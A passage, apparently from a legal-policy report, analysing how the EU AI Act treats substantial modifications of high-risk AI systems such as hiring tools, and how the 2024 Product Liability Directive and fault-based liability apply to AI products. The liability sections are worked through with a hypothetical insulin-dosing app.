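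Using the system for all jobs is a harder case to classify, because the system is still used for recruitment. Schnurr treats this as ambiguous and wants guidance on the threshold. The definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, which suggests that a system assessed for shop assistants has a new purpose when it ranks accountants. The competency profile wouldn't fit accountants either. A retailer that only added warehouse assistants would have a better argument that the purpose had not changed.

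Routine retraining on the same kind of data may still shift the model's performance slightly between demographic groups. The exception for planned learning depends on what the vendor, as the original provider, determined in advance, so the retailer can't create its own exception afterwards and would have to rely on a retraining procedure that the vendor had assessed. If the vendor never expected customers to retrain the model, even a modest shift could affect compliance and make the retailer the provider.

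Changing the weights involves no new code or training data, and the vendor supplied the controls, which is good evidence that it expected customers to use them. But the vendor may have tested only part of the range, such as the values between 40 and 60 on a slider that runs from 0 to 100. A retailer that gave a very high weight to unbroken employment could push parents who had taken time off to the bottom of the list. The vendor could avoid most of the uncertainty by limiting the slider to the range it has tested.

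Only the last change, the replacement, comes from the vendor. Nobody's role changes, and the vendor must do the new assessment if the replacement is substantial. The retailer may not notice the replacement.

Vendors also try out a new model before releasing it fully, for example by sending a random 5% of applications through it. Schnurr points out that this could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems can be tested in those conditions under Article 60, which requires a testing plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. Requiring a hiring tool to follow Article 60 seems right, because an applicant who gets a bad score during the trial still loses the interview.

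### Broad and narrow assessments

The law needs a fixed version against which to compare each update. Suppose each quarterly update widens the gap in pass rates between native and non-native speakers by one percentage point. Each update looks minor compared with the previous version, but after two years the gap is eight points wider than in the version the company assessed.

Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would create more work. Article 3(23) already refers to the initial assessment, so a company that compared each release with its original test results would catch much of this gradual change with fairly little effort.

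The provider writes that assessment and chooses how broad to make it, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. A narrow assessment might cover one version of the model, used with fixed weights to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The provider has less to test, but a customer that wants anything else may have to become a provider itself. A broad assessment might cover all retail jobs, a range of weights, and annual retraining with limits on how far the results may shift. Customers get more freedom, and the provider takes on more testing and more of the responsibility.

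A provider has to show that the system meets the requirements across the whole range of changes the provider describes, so it can't simply write that the system may change in any way. But a hiring tool needs no outside assessor, so its vendor could describe a wide range after testing only a small part of it, and perhaps nobody else would examine the claim until something went wrong.

Schnurr's recommendations lean towards exempting routine updates from a new assessment, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, and companies like these would benefit from that approach. The concern is still reasonable, because a rule that punished the software company for fixing its transcription errors would harm applicants too.

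### Plans approved in advance for American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical device before the device goes on sale. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve these "predetermined change control plans". The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

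The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company that makes software for reading mammograms might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum share of cancers the new version must detect. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the company doesn't need a new submission to release a version that passes. A change outside the plan may need one, and the company can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

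The AI Act's approach is similar, since a provider that plans ahead can avoid a new assessment. The main difference is that nobody outside the company has to approve the plan for a hiring tool. FDA review gives hospitals and patients more reason to trust a plan, but it takes up the manufacturer's time and requires regulators who understand the technology. The European Union could get some of this benefit by requiring outside review only when a hiring tool's provider wants an unusually broad assessment.

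Neither approach deals easily with a change that nobody can describe yet. A vendor can plan to retrain its own model on next year's applications, but it can hardly know how another company's next general-purpose model will score them. It could still commit to tests that any replacement must pass. A plan also does not make up for weak testing of the first version, and the early recalls that Lee and colleagues found suggest that this testing is sometimes weak. Even an update that follows its plan perfectly can disrupt other suppliers' systems that rely on the updated system's output.

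### General-purpose systems have no starting point

The same general-purpose chatbot can summarise a contract and compare job applicants. If its provider hasn't put it on the market as a high-risk system, it has no initial conformity assessment against which to judge a change. The test then has to be the part of Article 25 that concerns a change of purpose.

That works well enough when a company makes a deliberate choice. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects a chatbot to a tool that takes a job description and CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, even if it hasn't altered the model.

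Now suppose the company gives all its employees the same chatbot as a general assistant. Staff in human resources still rank applicants themselves, but they ask the chatbot to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare skills, experience and degrees systematically. The summaries look like office work, but the comparisons are quite close to evaluating candidates, which Annex III covers, even though nobody decided to build a recruitment system. Schnurr raises the same problem for university teachers who use a chatbot to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand.

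A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers and universities into providers of high-risk systems. They would have to assess a model they can't inspect, and some would probably ban chatbots instead. With a high threshold, an employer could let a chatbot do most of the applicant screening without any of the duties that apply to a specialised hiring tool. A workable rule might depend on how much the output influences who gets an interview, but to apply it, an employer would have to know how its staff use the chatbot.

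The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification address part of this based on how the original provider markets its system. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will be taken to intend those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples promote them. A chatbot company that advertises help with shortlisting could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system before any customer changes it.

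AI agents make the idea of a change of purpose even harder to apply. An employer might ask an agent to "sort out the vacancies in the Leeds shop", and the agent might decide by itself to search the company's files and rank the applicants. Article 25 applies to a party that modified the intended purpose, and here neither the agent's provider nor the employer clearly did. Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That helps to classify the system, but it doesn't settle which company has to do the conformity assessment.

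### The guidelines the Commission has promised

The Commission is legally required to write guidelines on substantial modification. The current wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, sets no deadline for them, but it sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product rules. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported that the AI Office would develop several sets of guidelines during 2026. The Commission's list, as reposted in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

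Schnurr was still waiting for the guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published them by early December. Companies have a year left before the rules for hiring tools apply. The delay matters most to vendors now deciding how broad to make their initial assessments, because it's much easier to plan for a change than to argue later that it was minor.

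The Commission has explained the same concept for another law. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in almost the same way. On 27 July 2026 the Commission issued guidance on that law with 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. In an earlier draft of the guidance, the test was whether an update opens new routes for attackers or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

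Schnurr recommends borrowing this method for the AI Act, with lists of changes that do and don't make a system count as new, and writing the guidance for engineers as well as lawyers. The security examples won't help much with hiring tools, because an update can fix every security flaw and still make a tool's scores less fair.

### A new product and a new ten-year period

Product liability law mostly uses safety law's threshold for when an updated system counts as a new one. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a modification as substantial if the relevant product safety rules do. For a high-risk AI system, those rules presumably include the AI Act.

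Where safety rules set no threshold, the directive has its own test. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The directive's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding in the same way, describe a looser test, under which a change to the product's risk profile could be enough by itself.

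A substantially modified product counts as a new one, which restarts the time limit for claims. Suppose an insulin pump with AI dosing software goes on the market in March 2029. An injured patient normally loses the right to compensation ten years later, in March 2039, unless she has already started proceedings. If a software update substantially modifies the pump in March 2035, a new ten-year period runs until March 2045. Minor updates don't affect the original period. For injuries that are slow to emerge, the limit is 25 years instead of ten.

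Continuous learning can also turn a system into a new product. Under Recital 40, the new product dates from when the modification is actually made. A release log will usually show when an update went out, but a pump that learns from its patient could gradually cross the threshold over several months. The parties would need saved versions or performance records to argue about the date, and a court might have to choose a somewhat arbitrary one.

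Learning that the manufacturer described in its initial assessment does not count as a substantial modification under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, so it probably doesn't restart the ten years either. If the pump learned a dangerous dosing pattern in 2038 and injured the patient in 2040, her claim would be too late, even though the pattern was only two years old. A broad change plan therefore spares the manufacturer repeated assessments and can also leave injured people with less time to claim. Legislators may not have intended this, and courts might avoid it by reading the two laws separately.

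Article 8(2) of the directive also makes the modifier liable as a manufacturer if it acted outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied the product or put it into service. For example, if a medical technology firm retrains the pump's dosing software for children without the manufacturer's consent and sells the modified pumps to clinics, the family of a child who receives an overdose can claim against the firm. The firm can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its modification didn't affect, such as a leaking valve.

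The original manufacturer could argue that the dosing defect arose after it sold the pump. It can't use that defence if the substantial modification was within its control, for example because it made or authorised the change.

The law is less clear when a company modifies a product only for its own use. The directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product that wasn't on the market beforehand, and the original pump was already on the market. But if the modified pump is legally a new product, its first use after the change should count as putting it into service. This question will rarely matter for the retailer with the hiring tool, because the directive doesn't cover the loss of a job.

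### Systems already on the market

A modification can also bring an old system under new law. The AI Act exempts hiring tools already on the market when its high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027, but a tool loses this exemption if its design changes significantly after that date.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the decisive date is when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully reached the market. A single copy sold on 1 December 2027 would therefore exempt later identical copies. General-purpose models get no such open-ended exemption, and developers that released theirs before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

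The phrase "significant changes in their designs" differs from "substantial modification", and it's unclear how far the two overlap. The usual test won't work as written, because an exempt tool may never have had a conformity assessment to compare it with. A retailer that starts using an old tool to decide which employees to promote has changed the tool's purpose, but arguably not its design. If only design counts, an unassessed tool could move into a new high-risk use and keep its exemption. The Commission's guidelines should address this case.

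The new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive that it replaces. Since a substantially modified product counts as new, an old product can move to the new directive when someone modifies it after that date. The two laws therefore treat the same redesign differently, depending on when it happens:

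| Event | AI Act's high-risk rules | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026: the software company first sells the tool | Don't apply yet | The 1985 directive applies |
| January 2027: it makes a major, unplanned redesign | The tool can still qualify for the exemption | The new directive probably applies to the redesigned tool |
| January 2028: it makes another major, unplanned redesign | The company must comply in full | The new directive applies, and a new ten-year period starts |

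For most of 2027, a company can redesign its hiring tool without losing the AI Act exemption, but the redesign may expose it to the new liability rules. The date of a modification could matter a great deal to someone with a covered injury, because the 1985 directive left unclear whether software was a product.

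## Strict liability for defective AI products in the EU

The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but a correction brought the date forward by a day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A rejected job applicant can't claim under the directive, so a medical example better shows how a claim works.

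Suppose a company launches an app in January 2029 that reads a patient's glucose sensor and recommends insulin doses. In May 2030 it releases an update with a new prediction model that handles exercise badly. On the evening of the release, a woman with diabetes comes home from a long run, and the app recommends nine units of insulin when six would have been safe. She injects nine, faints on the stairs, breaks her wrist and smashes her phone. She misses three weeks of work.

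Because liability is strict, she has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness.

### Whether the app is a product

The directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, whether the app runs on her phone or on the company's servers. It also covers related services, which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a cloud service delivers the sensor readings and the company controls that connection, the service counts as a component of the app. Internet access doesn't count, but an app that loses its connection and keeps recommending doses from a three-hour-old reading could itself be defective.

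Information is not a product under the directive, so a wrong dosing table in an e-book falls outside it. This exclusion seems a weak defence for a company whose app calculates a dose from a patient's own readings, because the recitals name AI systems as software that can cause damage when it runs. It is less clear how a court would treat a general chatbot that repeats a wrong figure from a website.

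The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a free dosing algorithm therefore aren't liable under it, but a company that builds their algorithm into a commercial app is liable for the algorithm's defects. Software doesn't qualify for the exclusion merely because it is free of charge. A developer who supplies software in exchange for personal data acts commercially, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, suspects that a free tool on a company's website wouldn't qualify either. That seems right, because the directive also covers products that businesses give away.

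### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim for their losses, and only for the kinds of damage the directive lists. In this case, the results would be:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills and lost wages | Yes | They result from a personal injury |
| Pain and suffering | Depends on the country | National law decides |
| Panic attacks whenever she injects | Yes, if medically recognised and certified | Psychological harm can be a personal injury |
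| A phone she uses for work and at home | Yes | The exclusion covers only property used exclusively for work |
| Work files on the phone | No | The exclusion covers data used even partly for work |
| A private glucose diary that the update erased | Yes, unless she can restore it for free | Loss of private data counts as damage |
| The price of the app | No | The defective product itself doesn't count |
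| Her employer's bill for a temporary worker | No | The employer is a company |

The 2024 Product Liability Directive removes the €500 threshold for property damage that applied under the 1985 directive. Under the earlier directive, a person whose only property loss was a €300 phone could not claim compensation for it.

Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. If the update makes the app less accurate for older women, but they all notice and stop using it, none of them can claim under the directive. If one of them is injured, she can claim for the injury, and the app's poor record with older women would be useful evidence of a defect.

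Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* quotes the German justice ministry as saying that product liability isn't about whether a purchased product works properly. The article adds that bad career advice from a language model wouldn't be covered. The EU's product liability directive leaves claims under other laws intact.

### Whether the app was defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so how much this particular patient trusted the app doesn't matter.

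When deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider all the circumstances, including its design and instructions, its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its interaction with other products. According to the recitals, people may expect particularly high levels of safety from life-sustaining medical devices. Many people with diabetes exercise, so an app that recommends too much insulin after a run is probably defective.

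If the company fixes the model two weeks later, the fix does not by itself prove that the May version was defective. A recall is relevant evidence but doesn't create a presumption of a defect. These rules are sensible, because companies would otherwise have a reason to delay repairs. But a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a software version are normally identical, so one patient's successful claim could help everyone who installed the May update.

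Now suppose there was no update, and the app gradually adjusted itself to her readings until it recommended nine units. Article 7 requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn after release affects its safety. According to Recital 32, this is because people can legitimately expect manufacturers to design software that doesn't develop hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to behave unexpectedly should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

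So the company can't avoid liability by saying that nobody programmed the app to recommend nine units. The patient could argue that the company should have limited the app's learning, for example by preventing the recommended dose from rising by more than 10% a week without a doctor's approval. The recital comes close to making a company liable for any harmful behaviour its product learns. But the binding article lists learning as one factor among several, so the patient would still have to show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

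### Poor oversight design and warnings to check the output

The app might display the warning "Always check the recommended dose before injecting." Under Recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating.

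After the experiments with Biro's physicians and Anthropic's testers, a company can hardly claim that it didn't expect users to miss errors. A tired patient who sees a plausible number will probably accept it. To check the dose properly, she would have to do the app's calculation herself.

A more specific warning might carry more weight. If the app carried a warning not to use its recommendations within four hours of exercise, the warning would be part of how the company presents the product and could affect what people may expect from it. She could reply that the app had access to her phone's activity data and should have stopped recommending doses during those four hours.

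Poor oversight design can probably be a defect in itself. The directive doesn't mention human oversight, but it covers design and compliance with safety requirements. An app that hides the glucose reading behind its recommendation, or makes the dose hard to change, gives the patient little chance to catch a mistake. The directive also treats a safety feature's failure to work as relevant to whether a product is defective. If the app has an alarm for unusual doses and it doesn't go off, the patient can compare this to the failure of a smoke alarm.

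For a high-risk system, she could also point to Article 14 of the AI Act. One of the article's stated aims is to reduce risks to health and safety, which she could cite if the company objected that the article is a general rule about AI rather than a product safety requirement.

A tool for hospital doctors would be a harder case. The public may reasonably expect a doctor to check a recommended dose, especially if the screen shows the readings behind it and the doctor has time to look, so the same wrong recommendation might make a home app defective but not the hospital tool. A company that relies on this argument should have to show that doctors catch such errors in practice. No court has yet decided a case like this under the new directive.

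### Why the manufacturer stays liable after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. This is fair to a kettle maker, which can't repair its products remotely. The German government justifies treating software differently on the grounds that manufacturers often keep control through updates and connected services, so they can still prevent defects (Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)).

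The directive removes this defence when the defect results from software, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. The dosing company released the May update itself, so it can't argue that the app was safe in January 2029.

Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it supplies or modifies something itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, either directly or through another company. An app that can receive updates therefore remains within the manufacturer's control even in years when the manufacturer doesn't release any.

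Merely allowing a connection doesn't amount to consent. If the patient connects a sensor that the company never approved, the company doesn't control the sensor, even if it recommended that brand. But if the company presents another firm's exercise tracker as part of its app, it can be liable for the tracker's defects alongside that firm.

It is less clear when control ends. Suppose the company announces in 2033 that it will no longer support the app, but it could still send an update. The definition depends on ability rather than willingness, so the announcement probably doesn't end the company's control. Reed Smith advises companies to document their support periods and decisions to end support, which would at least help them argue about when control ended.

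### Missing security updates

Suppose that in 2031 a researcher publishes details of a flaw that lets attackers alter glucose readings. The company ignores it, and an attacker uses it to make the app recommend a dangerous dose. The company can't defend itself by arguing that the flaw became dangerous only after the sale. It also can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because a third party's actions don't reduce what a manufacturer owes for a defective product.

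But the directive expressly creates no duty to supply updates (Recital 51), so nobody can use it to demand a patch before an injury occurs. Those duties come from other laws, such as the rules on medical devices. Under the directive, the company may leave the flaw open, but it has to pay if this makes the app defective and somebody gets hurt.

If the company released a patch and the patient didn't install it, the company isn't liable for a missing update. A court can also reduce or refuse compensation if she was negligent. She would have a good counterargument if the app never told her about the patch.

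The recital mostly discusses cybersecurity, but the article refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety". This wording seems broad enough to cover a dosing model whose code is unchanged but which has become dangerous because the patients it is used on have changed.

### Whom she can sue

The app company is the obvious defendant. If it bought the prediction model from another developer, the patient can also sue that developer, provided the model was defective and made the app defective. The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect resulted from the app's design or from the app company's instructions. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays may have a claim against the other.

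If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue a fulfilment service provider, a company that handles tasks such as storage and dispatch. A distributor is liable only if she can't identify any of these parties in the EU and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. The same applies to an online platform that leads customers to think it provides the product. She can also sue a company that counts as a manufacturer because it substantially modified the app.

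An authorised representative may be a small office with few assets. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German parliament has asked the government to consider mandatory liability insurance for these representatives and a privately financed compensation fund. The directive lets member states use such funds to compensate people when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist.

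The doctor who recommended the app isn't liable under the directive merely for doing so. A claim against her would normally depend on fault.

### Getting the company's evidence

The patient knows what dose she saw on the screen, but the company has the test results, the update history and probably the logs. Once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Her phone records, a hospital report and the timing of the update might be enough to make the claim plausible.

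Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, so she can't demand every document the company has about the app. Mondaq's summary of the German draft mentions technical documentation, design records, test materials and monitoring data. The company may also have to compile information it already has into new documents, such as a table of how often each version recommended unusually high doses. A court can order it to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters a lot when the evidence would otherwise be several million lines of raw logs.

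Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see a document or attend a hearing. The company can also ask for evidence from the patient, such as her record of meals and injections.

German experts disagreed about these rules at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026)). Julian Kulaga, representing the chambers of industry and commerce, wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. Felix Methmann, from the federation of consumer organisations, wanted people to have a right to disclosure before they sue. The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little practical need for such a right, because a company that expects a disclosure order has a reason to share its evidence early and discourage a hopeless lawsuit. His argument is weaker when the evidence is damaging, because the company then has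 good reason to wait and the patient has to risk the cost of a lawsuit to see it.

Wagner also doubted that Germany had the power to extend disclosure to third parties. The German parliament did so anyway, and it seems to have had that power, because Recital 43 lists third parties among the matters the directive doesn't regulate. A German court can now order a supplier or a market surveillance authority to disclose evidence. Germany also introduced a procedure in which an independent expert examines sensitive material, such as source code or training data, before the other side sees it.

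### The rebuttable presumptions

Article 10 lets a court presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations. The company can rebut every one of these presumptions.

| What happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The app was defective |
| The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The app was defective |
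| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | The app was defective |
| The app was defective, and damage of this kind is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the patient shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. If the app had recommended 90 units instead of six, the malfunction would have been obvious. Nine units looks like an ordinary dose, so she would probably need another way to prove the defect. Many harmful AI errors look plausible, so the presumption of defectiveness is less useful for AI than for products such as bottles.

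Under Recital 46, a product that lacks a legally required means of recording its operation counts as breaking a mandatory safety rule. If the dosing app is high-risk and lacks the logging function the AI Act requires, the court should presume a defect.

But some people won't benefit from this rule. If a similar app falls under the AI Act's exemption for older systems, its lack of logs wouldn't trigger the presumption on that basis. The recital also covers products that can't record their operation, but not companies that delete their records after the AI Act's six-month minimum.

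The presumption for cases of excessive difficulty will probably matter most for AI. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty. According to Recital 48, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or how its characteristics make causation hard to establish. The recital gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity.

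She must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the faulty model caused the overdose and a 40% chance that she entered her dinner wrongly. She would lose under the ordinary standard in a country whose courts require a high degree of probability. The directive doesn't specify what "likely" means, but if it means more probable than not, the court would presume causation and the company would have to disprove it. The company might do so with a log showing that she entered twice as many carbohydrates as she ate.

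The law firm Jones Day reports that Sweden interprets the presumptions as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice, and warns that makers of complex products will have to prove their products are safe. This somewhat overstates the change, because according to Recital 48 the aim is to avoid a reversal, and a patient with no evidence beyond her injury would still lose. But a company that can't reconstruct what its app did will find it very hard to rebut a presumption, so it has good reason to keep detailed logs for longer than the law requires.

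### The development risk defence

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that its engineers hadn't read the relevant research.

It also should not be enough that the model is hard to interpret. A test with simulated exercise data would have shown that the model recommended nine units, even if nobody can explain why.

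For an ordinary product, the relevant time is when it goes on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the period of control matters too. Suppose that in 2031 scientists discover that fever distorts glucose readings in a way nobody could have detected before, and another patient is injured because of this in 2032. If the company could still update the app in 2031, the defence should fail, because the flaw became discoverable while the company could still act. If the company had permanently lost the ability to update the app in 2030, the defence could succeed.

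Article 11 is slightly ambiguous because it refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control, so a company could argue that the defence only has to hold for one of them. Recital 52 refers only to the period of control, which supports the stricter reading. Under the looser reading, the company could learn about the fever problem, do nothing for a year and still have a defence.

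The stricter reading gives companies a reason to stop updates early. Other laws that require updates may limit this, and a company that abandons its app could lose customers.

### Other defences and time limits

The company can also escape liability by proving that it never put the app on the market, or that complying with a legal requirement directly caused the defect. The second defence applies only if the requirement itself made the app unsafe, for example by prescribing a faulty dosing formula, so following safety rules is not generally enough.

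Member states can't cap the company's liability to the patient, just as the company can't limit it by contract.

She has three years to start proceedings from when she knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. If she first has reason to suspect the update in September 2031, when a newspaper reports similar injuries, she has until September 2034. The overall limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to emerge, also applies. For this app, it ends in January 2039 or January 2054, unless a substantial modification restarts it.

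### Which countries have transposed the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, which they must do before people can use it against a company. By early December, at least five had adopted the necessary laws. Reed Smith lists Hungary (December 2025), Lithuania (June 2026) and Croatia (July 2026). A&O Shearman reports that Germany published its act on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament passed a law on 29 October, according to Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu, ko radījušas nekvalitatīvas preces*.

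Other countries had little time left to meet the deadline. Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill on the parliament's website on 4 December. On the same day, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland hadn't published a draft, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. The Dutch government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026) shows that the Dutch bill was still before the lower house in September. The bill takes effect only once both chambers have passed it (Rijksoverheid's *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten* (2026)). Reed Smith's late-summer count found no publicly known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, though some of them may have acted since.

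National laws are supposed to be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive, except where it allows a choice. However, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Reed Smith and Jones Day report several differences. Many of the texts they compared were drafts, so the details may have changed.

| Issue | The directive | National differences |
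|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of proof | Must be "excessive" | The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording |
| Psychological harm | Must be medically recognised | The Dutch and Lithuanian drafts don't expressly require this |
| Creating new documents | Companies may have to compile them | Denmark's draft expressly allows such orders; Finland's covers only how companies present existing evidence |
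| Development risk defence | Available unless a country departs from it | Finland doesn't allow it; Hungary limits it for medicines; Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering |
| Distributors | Liable if they fail to identify another responsible party | Denmark's draft also makes them liable unless they prove they weren't at fault |

The directive expressly lets countries depart from the development risk defence under certain conditions, but it does not expressly let them lower the threshold for difficulty of proof. The Finnish and Swedish wording, which Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes as friendlier to claimants, may therefore not survive a legal challenge. The difference in wording may have little effect in practice, because judges will have to decide what counts as difficult in either case.

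Latvia's law also covers certain services that can affect people's health or lives, while the directive generally excludes services. A Latvian patient might therefore have a claim over a faulty remote monitoring service that wouldn't count as part of a product elsewhere.

The European Commission can take action against countries that miss the deadline. It usually begins with a letter of formal notice that gives the government two months to reply, as it did over several other directives in September 2026 (The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026)). This won't immediately help someone injured by a new dosing app in one of those countries. She generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, so she would have to sue under the old national law, and the company could still argue that its app isn't a product.

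## Fault-based liability and blame for the overseer

Strict product liability doesn't help a rejected job applicant or cover most claims against the people who use an AI system. Such claims usually depend on fault, so the victim has to prove that somebody was careless. The overseer is often the easiest person to accuse because she made the last visible decision, even if she had little chance of making a better one.

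### What the victim has to prove

Suppose the hiring tool garbles an applicant's answers and gives her a score of 52 percent, below the retailer's cut-off of 60. A hiring manager approves her rejection along with 200 others. To succeed in a fault-based claim, the applicant generally has to show that a person or company owed her a duty, acted carelessly, and thereby caused her loss.

She could accuse the software company, the developer of a model inside the tool, the retailer or the manager, but she hasn't seen any of them at work. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal that never became law, warned that this problem could stop people from claiming at all, because victims might face high costs before they knew whom to sue.

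A wrong score doesn't prove carelessness, because even a well-tested tool makes mistakes. The applicant would have to show what a careful company would have done differently, such as testing the transcription module on accented speech. The manager may not have been careless in making her 200 approvals either, because the retailer gave her an hour for all of them.

Causation may be even harder to prove. If the applicant proves that nobody tested the tool on accented speech, she must also show that testing would have led to a better transcript and a score above 60. Even with that score, she might not have got the job. If the retailer interviewed five people for one vacancy, her chance was perhaps 20%. French courts can compensate people for a lost chance, but German courts generally don't, so in Germany she might get nothing for missing out on the job.

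A hospital patient has a similar problem with a shorter chain of events. Suppose a nurse enters an outdated body weight into a dosing tool, and the tool recommends too much of a drug. The patient can prove the nurse's mistake fairly easily, but can't find out whether the tool would have recommended the same dose with the correct weight without access to the system.

### Broken oversight duties and the employer's liability

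Breaching an oversight rule can help show carelessness. In Germany, the breach can directly support a claim if the rule is meant to protect people like the claimant. Elsewhere, a court may treat the rule as evidence of how a careful company would have behaved.

For example, if the retailer's own records show that the manager had no training and 18 seconds for each application, the applicant has good evidence that the retailer neglected its duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to train and support her. The same evidence helps to defend the manager.

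No court has decided whether Article 26 protects individuals in the sense German law requires, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights suggests it does. A company could reply that the European Commission described the Act's requirements as preventing harm but not providing relief to individual victims, and proposed a separate directive for that reason.

Employers are often liable for their staff as well. In France, an employer is liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. An employee who stays within the job she was given is generally not liable to the victim. A German employer can avoid this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, though it may still be liable for organising the work badly.

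A German claimant can therefore have a reason to sue the manager personally. Employment law would usually make the retailer cover some or all of the damages, unless she had been grossly negligent or acted on purpose. Even if an employer pays an overseer's damages, she must serve any criminal sentence herself.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The Commission's proposal left each country to define fault and damage. It concentrated on the problems of getting evidence and proving a link between a careless act and what the AI system did.

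Under Article 3, a court could have ordered a provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence. (The final AI Act calls users "deployers.") An applicant could have asked for this order before suing if her claim was plausible and the company had already refused her request. German consumer groups later wanted this right in product liability cases. Once she had sued, she could also have obtained evidence from a company she wasn't suing, after making proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

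The limits on disclosure would have resembled those in the product liability directive. If a defendant disobeyed the disclosure order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could still have tried to rebut this presumption.

Article 4 dealt with causation, but only with part of it:

| What has to be established | Who would have had to prove it |
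|---|---|
| The defendant broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm | The victim, unless the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order |
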